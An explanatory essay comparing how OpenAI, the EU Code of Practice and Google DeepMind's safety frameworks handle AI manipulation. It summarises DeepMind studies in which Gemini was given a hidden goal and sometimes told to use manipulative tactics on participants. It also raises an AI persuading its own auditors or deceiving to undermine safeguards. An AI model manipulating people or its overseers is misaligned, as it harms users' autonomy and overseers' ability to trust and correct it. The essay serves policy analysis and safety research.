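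The current framework touches on the manipulation of overseers. OpenAI's list of areas that need more research includes a model's ability to undermine its safeguards, including by deception, and its ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks." These areas don't yet have capability thresholds like those for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

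Manipulation reappeared in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no capability levels for it, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Monitoring can detect a propagandist's account, but it may miss a delusion that builds over weeks.

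The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI defines manipulation more broadly than OpenAI's framework does. It covers strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers," particularly through multi-turn conversations and where people can't detect the influence. This includes an AI that manipulates a few powerful people. OpenAI's framework follows the code's wording closely on cyberattacks and weapons, but its description of manipulation leaves out decision-makers and multi-turn conversations.

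CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that follow the code's safety chapter must always assess harmful manipulation. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

The code's definition fits accidental harm poorly, since a sycophantic chatbot has no strategy and no target. Delusions could still count as a risk to public mental health, one of the examples the code says companies should draw on when looking for further risks. But the code lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. It also suggests that a period of at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. The minimum is about as long as the month-long attachment trials, so a company that took only that long could not observe effects that take longer to appear.

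Google went further on September 22, 2025, when it introduced a specific threshold for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, in ways likely to cause severe harm. This wording fits one-on-one conversations much better than propaganda posts.

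Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit a model's abilities. Google doesn't mention persuasion in its separate threshold for models that might evade basic oversight and undermine human control. It is unclear which threshold would cover an AI that persuaded its own auditors to approve it.

Google DeepMind also tests for manipulation with real people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies in which 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India took part. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal. They told it to use manipulative tactics with some participants, while with others they didn't mention such tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read information cards that also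 favoured one side, so the studies measured what conversation added to the effect of slanted reading. Afterwards, participants could commit to an action and put money behind their choice.

The model could change both beliefs and behaviour. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that it was least effective on health and that success in one subject didn't predict success in another. The results also differed between countries. A company therefore can't assume that a test result from one subject in one country applies to other subjects and countries.

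The condition without manipulative instructions is useful for thinking about an AI with its own aims, because it shows how often a model manipulates when it has a goal but nobody has told it to manipulate. The model was most manipulative when told to be. The comparison to an AI with its own aims is limited, since the researchers supplied the goal and kept the stakes low. Akbulut and colleagues argue that small harms are still worth measuring because they could add up across society.

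King says that Google DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to test influence on deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents. King mentions no plan to follow people through weeks or months of conversation.
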